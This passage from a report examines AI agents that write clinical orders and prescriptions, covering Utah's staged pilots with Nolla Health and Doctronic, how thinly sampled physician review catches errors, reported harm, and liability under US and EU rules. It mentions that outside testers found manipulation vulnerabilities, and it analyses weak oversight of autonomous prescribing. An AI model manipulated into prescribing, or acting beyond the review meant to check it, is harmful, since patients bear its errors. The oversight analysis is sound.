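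Utah has since gone further. In October it approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One company, Nolla Health, has permission to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes its stages:

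| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No published limit | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The AI will therefore prescribe on its own from the second stage, which could have begun in November at the earliest. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be up to 3%, and with 500 patients it could be up to 0.6%. Acne treatment is a sensible place to start because most mistakes will do little harm, but for the same reason, the absence of serious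 events is a weak test of the AI's judgement.

Sampling in the third stage can measure an error rate but protects few individual patients. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would include one of them on average, and about a third of the time it would include none.

### Reported harm

There seems to be no published report of a patient harmed by an order that a language-model agent wrote to a clinical record. In Utah, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated its disagreements with clinicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". But outside testers found vulnerabilities that someone could exploit by deliberately manipulating the system.

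This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because few agents can write orders yet and physicians were still approving every renewal in the pilot. Incident reports also miss most errors, as the log searches for wrong-patient orders showed.

### Who is answerable

American rules mostly assume that a person decides whether to act on software's advice. Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that drafts an order for a doctor to check against the chart might qualify, depending on what else it does. An agent that places the order itself would have difficulty qualifying, because nobody reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. *Agentic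 AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), written for an association of record vendors and a physician committee, argues that the guidance and other American rules do not yet fully address systems that act.

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

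Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems will have to allow effective human oversight, and the overseers should be aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed the Act's duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Existing rules on medical devices and professional conduct apply in the meantime.

A clinician who signs a draft is normally responsible for it, as for any other order. OpenAI also leaves care decisions with clinicians. This responsibility gives clinicians a reason to read drafts carefully, but it can also make them answerable for errors that the software's design made hard to notice. Whether the hospital or the vendor shares the liability depends on local law and the contract between them.

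The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for operating and monitoring its AI prescription-renewal system, and leaves harmed patients free to seek any legal remedy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that, in return, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract.

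Drug Topics reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone. The company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable. A pharmacist who questions such a prescription may reach a physician who has never seen it. The name on an order is useful for assigning blame, but it no longer shows that a person checked the order. To show that, a hospital needs a log of what the agent retrieved and drafted, and what the clinician opened and changed before signing.
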